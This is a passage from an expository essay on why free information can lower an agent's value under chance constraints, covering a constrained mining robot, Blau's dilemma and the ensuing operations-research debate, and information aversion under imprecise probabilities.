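Li and Pozzi also tried a more flexible rule. The regulator can wait longer before requiring a repair when further inspections are coming, so its best threshold rises to 44% with the noisy inspection and to 52% with a more accurate one. Letting the owner use these thresholds makes inspections less harmful, because the rule is then closer to what the owner would choose.

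### Limits under which free information is harmless

The loss disappears if the limit applies only to the average chance of failure, measured from the start. The robot can then mine for type 1 whatever the signal, which fails in 10% of runs and earns 45, just as before. A policy that ignores a free signal produces the same runs with the same probabilities as it would without the signal, so it still meets any limit that depends only on those probabilities, including a chance constraint measured from the start.

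Under such a limit, the signal can be very useful. If the robot may fail in at most 5% of runs, its best average without the signal is 35. With the signal, it can average about 43.4 by mining whenever it receives "type 1" and in 37.5% of the cases in which it receives "type 2". Mining after "type 1" leads to failure in 2% of all runs, and mining after "type 2" leads to failure in another 3%.

This requires the robot to keep to its plan. If it planned again after the signal under the original limit, the time inconsistency described earlier would return, and with a limit of 0.1 its average would be 43.3 instead of 45. The recursively constrained model avoids the inconsistency, but because it applies a limit after every history, information can lower the agent's value. In the simplified cave, a rover that could not take a reading would earn 12 in tunnel A, while a rover that gets the free reading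 earns 10 on route B.

A payoff floor also has to hold after every history, but free information doesn't make it harder to meet. If every run of a plan ends above the floor, so does every run that remains possible after a signal. In the test for allowed actions, a free observation leaves the remaining requirement unchanged and can only remove states from the belief support, so every action that was allowed before is still allowed.

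With a floor of 20, the robot without a safe mode must sense first and earns 25. The 80% signal makes no difference, because both types remain possible. A free signal that correctly names the type half the time and is otherwise blank would raise the average to 37.5, because the robot would mine at once when it knew the type and use its sensor when it did not.

### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers came across negative information values in the 1970s, in chance-constrained programming, a method for choosing the cheapest plan that keeps the probability of a shortfall below a limit. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which

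$$0 > \text{EVSI} > \text{EVPI}.$$

The expected value of sample information (EVSI), such as the result of a survey or test, was negative. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was even lower.

The same pattern appears in a hypothetical factory. Demand is 10 units on 95% of days and 100 units on the other 5%. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the probability of a shortage, given what the manager knows that morning, may be at most 5%. With no information, the manager makes 10 units every day, at a cost of 10. With a perfect forecast, the manager has to make 100 units on each busy day, because a shortage would otherwise be certain, and the average cost rises to 14.5. If the manager instead has an alarm that announces 40% of the busy days and is never false, the chance of high demand on days without an alarm is about 3.1%, so making 10 units on those days still meets the limit. The average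 cost is then $0.98\times10 + 0.02\times100 = 11.8$. Compared with having no information, the alarm is worth −1.8 and the perfect forecast −4.5.

The limit lets a manager with no forecast be short on 5% of days. A manager with a perfect forecast faces a probability of being short that is either 0 or 1 each morning, so cannot use that allowance.

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had helped develop chance-constrained programming, answered Blau in a short note, *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Charnes and Cooper, 1975). They separated the puzzle that perfect information and a sample both have negative value from the puzzle that perfect information is worth less than the sample. They also objected that Blau went on to draw broad contrasts between Bayesian and classical statistics but only hinted at them.

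Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) made a broader criticism in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*. They compared chance-constrained programming with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner can correct a shortfall afterwards for a penalty, and stressed that two models can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent. They concluded that chance-constrained programming is seriously deficient for modelling decisions, and found little evidence that its users took the necessary care.

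The factory shows how large the economic difference can be. Suppose it can buy missing units at 10 each, and the manager minimises the total cost without any limit on shortages. The best production plans are then exactly the same as under the 5% limit, with or without information:

| | No information | Alarm | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average production cost | 10 | 11.8 | 14.5 |
| Days with a shortage | 5% | 3% | 0 |
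| Average cost including emergency purchases | 55 | 38.8 | 14.5 |

In the recourse model, the alarm is worth 16.2 and the perfect forecast 40.5. The chance-constrained model counts the extra production but not the benefit of preventing shortages, so the alarm and the forecast both appear as losses.

In *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983), Charnes and Cooper argued that their critics had wrongly analysed a very simple, artificial example and used it to condemn the whole method. Hogan, Morris and Thompson answered in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) that this point was tangential and did not affect their conclusions.

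Meanwhile, *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986) compared the best attainable values under different assumptions about what the planner knows. Another dispute had already begun over whether Bayesian methods could remove the anomaly. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, derived the value of a sample for both kinds of model, using a utility function to represent the chance-constrained problem. With that utility function, the anomaly did not appear. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming”*, objected that the utility problem was not equivalent to the original one, so the result did not refute Blau. Jagannathan's *Response* gave a counterexample to a result on which he said LaValle's objection depended. Nau (1987),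 in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, reviewed the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

LaValle seems to have been right on the general point that a better-behaved substitute does not refute the example. The recourse model of the factory yields the same plans as the chance constraint but gives information a different value, so the choice of plans does not determine the value of information. The recourse model may still better describe what the manager cares about.

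### Information aversion without a safety limit

An agent's preferences alone can also give it reason to avoid free information. Iskandar (2026) reviews work on this in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*. Peter Wakker showed that preferences that violate the independence axiom can make an agent averse to information, and limits on averages violate that axiom too, as an earlier section explained. The constrained robot has a conflict that makes information unwelcome. Before the signal, it would rather plan to mine for type 1 in every case than plan to use the sensor after "type 2", but once it receives "type 2", it has to use the sensor.

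Edward Schlee found that perfect information still cannot hurt under a weak dominance condition. Roughly, an agent that learns the exact state can pick the best act for that state, and a plan that is best in every state should rank at least as high as any other. Blau's example does not contradict this, because a chance constraint can forbid the cheapest act precisely when the state is known, just as it forbids the factory manager with a perfect forecast from making 10 units on a busy day.

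Iskandar's own result concerns decision makers who cannot settle on one probability distribution and so consider a set of them. One cautious rule, $\Gamma$-maximin, ranks each plan by its lowest expected value over the set. Iskandar proves that information never has negative value under this rule if the agent's possible plans include those that ignore the signal. Otherwise, its value can be negative.

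The proof of the negative case uses a small bet. The agent sees a signal that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but doesn't see a second number, which is also 0 or 1. The bet gains 1 if the two numbers match and loses 1 if they differ. The agent does not know whether they always match or always differ. Without information, it declines the bet and has a guaranteed value of 0. If it must respond to the signal by betting after one value and declining after the other, its guaranteed value is −1/2, because it loses 1 half the time if the numbers always differ. If it may ignore the signal, it declines every time and its guaranteed value is 0 again.

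In health economics, where Iskandar applies the theory, an analyst can leave a treatment policy unchanged after an inconclusive study, so the condition holds. It fails for a robot that must meet a limit at every belief, because the limit forbids the robot from ignoring new information and continuing as before.

A free signal can lower an agent's value even when the agent could ignore it, if the agent re-evaluates its options after each observation. With the same two numbers, suppose a different bet gains 60 if the hidden number is 1 and loses 40 if it is 0. Before the signal, the hidden number is 1 with probability one half under every distribution in the set, so the bet has an expected value of 10 and a $\Gamma$-maximin agent accepts it. After either signal, the hidden number is certainly 1 under one distribution and certainly 0 under another. The worst expected value is then −40, so the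 agent declines and gets 0. An agent that committed in advance to ignoring the signal would accept the bet, with its expected value of 10.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories they consider. They stress that the answer depends on how one thinks an agent should handle a sequence of choices, in particular whether it can rely on its later self to carry out a plan. Whether a limit on average cost makes information harmful also depends on whether the agent can rely on its later self in this way.

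### Whether a negative value discredits the limit

Blau's result looks like a dilemma if the limit is meant to express what the agent wants, since someone who wants only a high payoff and few failures has no reason to avoid free information. But the limit may protect other people, whose interests the agent's payoff doesn't include.

Suppose that each failure of the mining robot does damage worth 200 to people other than its owner. A regulator who counts both the ore and the damage values mining with a failure probability of $f$ at

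$$50(1-f) - 200f,$$

which equals the 25 from sensing when $f$ is 0.1. A limit of 0.1 at every belief is then exactly the regulator's preferred rule. The signal reduces failures from 10% of runs to 2%. By the regulator's count, it raises the total value from 25 to $42.5 - 0.02\times 200 = 38.5$. The owner loses 2.5 and everyone else gains 16. Li and Pozzi make the same point about repairs: information has a negative value only for the owner, never for a regulator whose rule is optimal by the regulator's own costs.

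This defence works only if the limit suits the task. For a robot that also has a safe mode, damage of 200 would require a limit of 5%, because the alternative to guessing is worth 37.5 instead of 25. A single limit for both robots would treat the same damage as more serious in one task than in the other. Hogan and colleagues' preference for models with explicit costs is reasonable in such cases, if somebody can estimate the damage.

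A limit that applies at every belief can also express a duty about known risks. Many people would judge a company more harshly for sending a vehicle into a tunnel it knew was probably blocked than for an accident it had no reason to expect. On that view, it is reasonable for the limit to become stricter after bad news. But such a duty gives the company a reason to avoid learning about risks. If the robot's owner is allowed to decline the signal, the owner will do so, and the robot will fail in 10% of runs while obeying the limit.

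A designer who wants a limit that applies at every belief should therefore not let the agent decide what it observes, at least near the limit. The regulator could require the signal, or pay the owner slightly more than 2.5 to accept it, which is far less than the 16 in damage it prevents. If the designer bears all the costs and nobody else is at risk, the designer has less reason to keep a limit under which the agent does better without information. A limit measured from the start, or a penalty for failure, would let the robot use the signal when it helped and ignore it otherwise.
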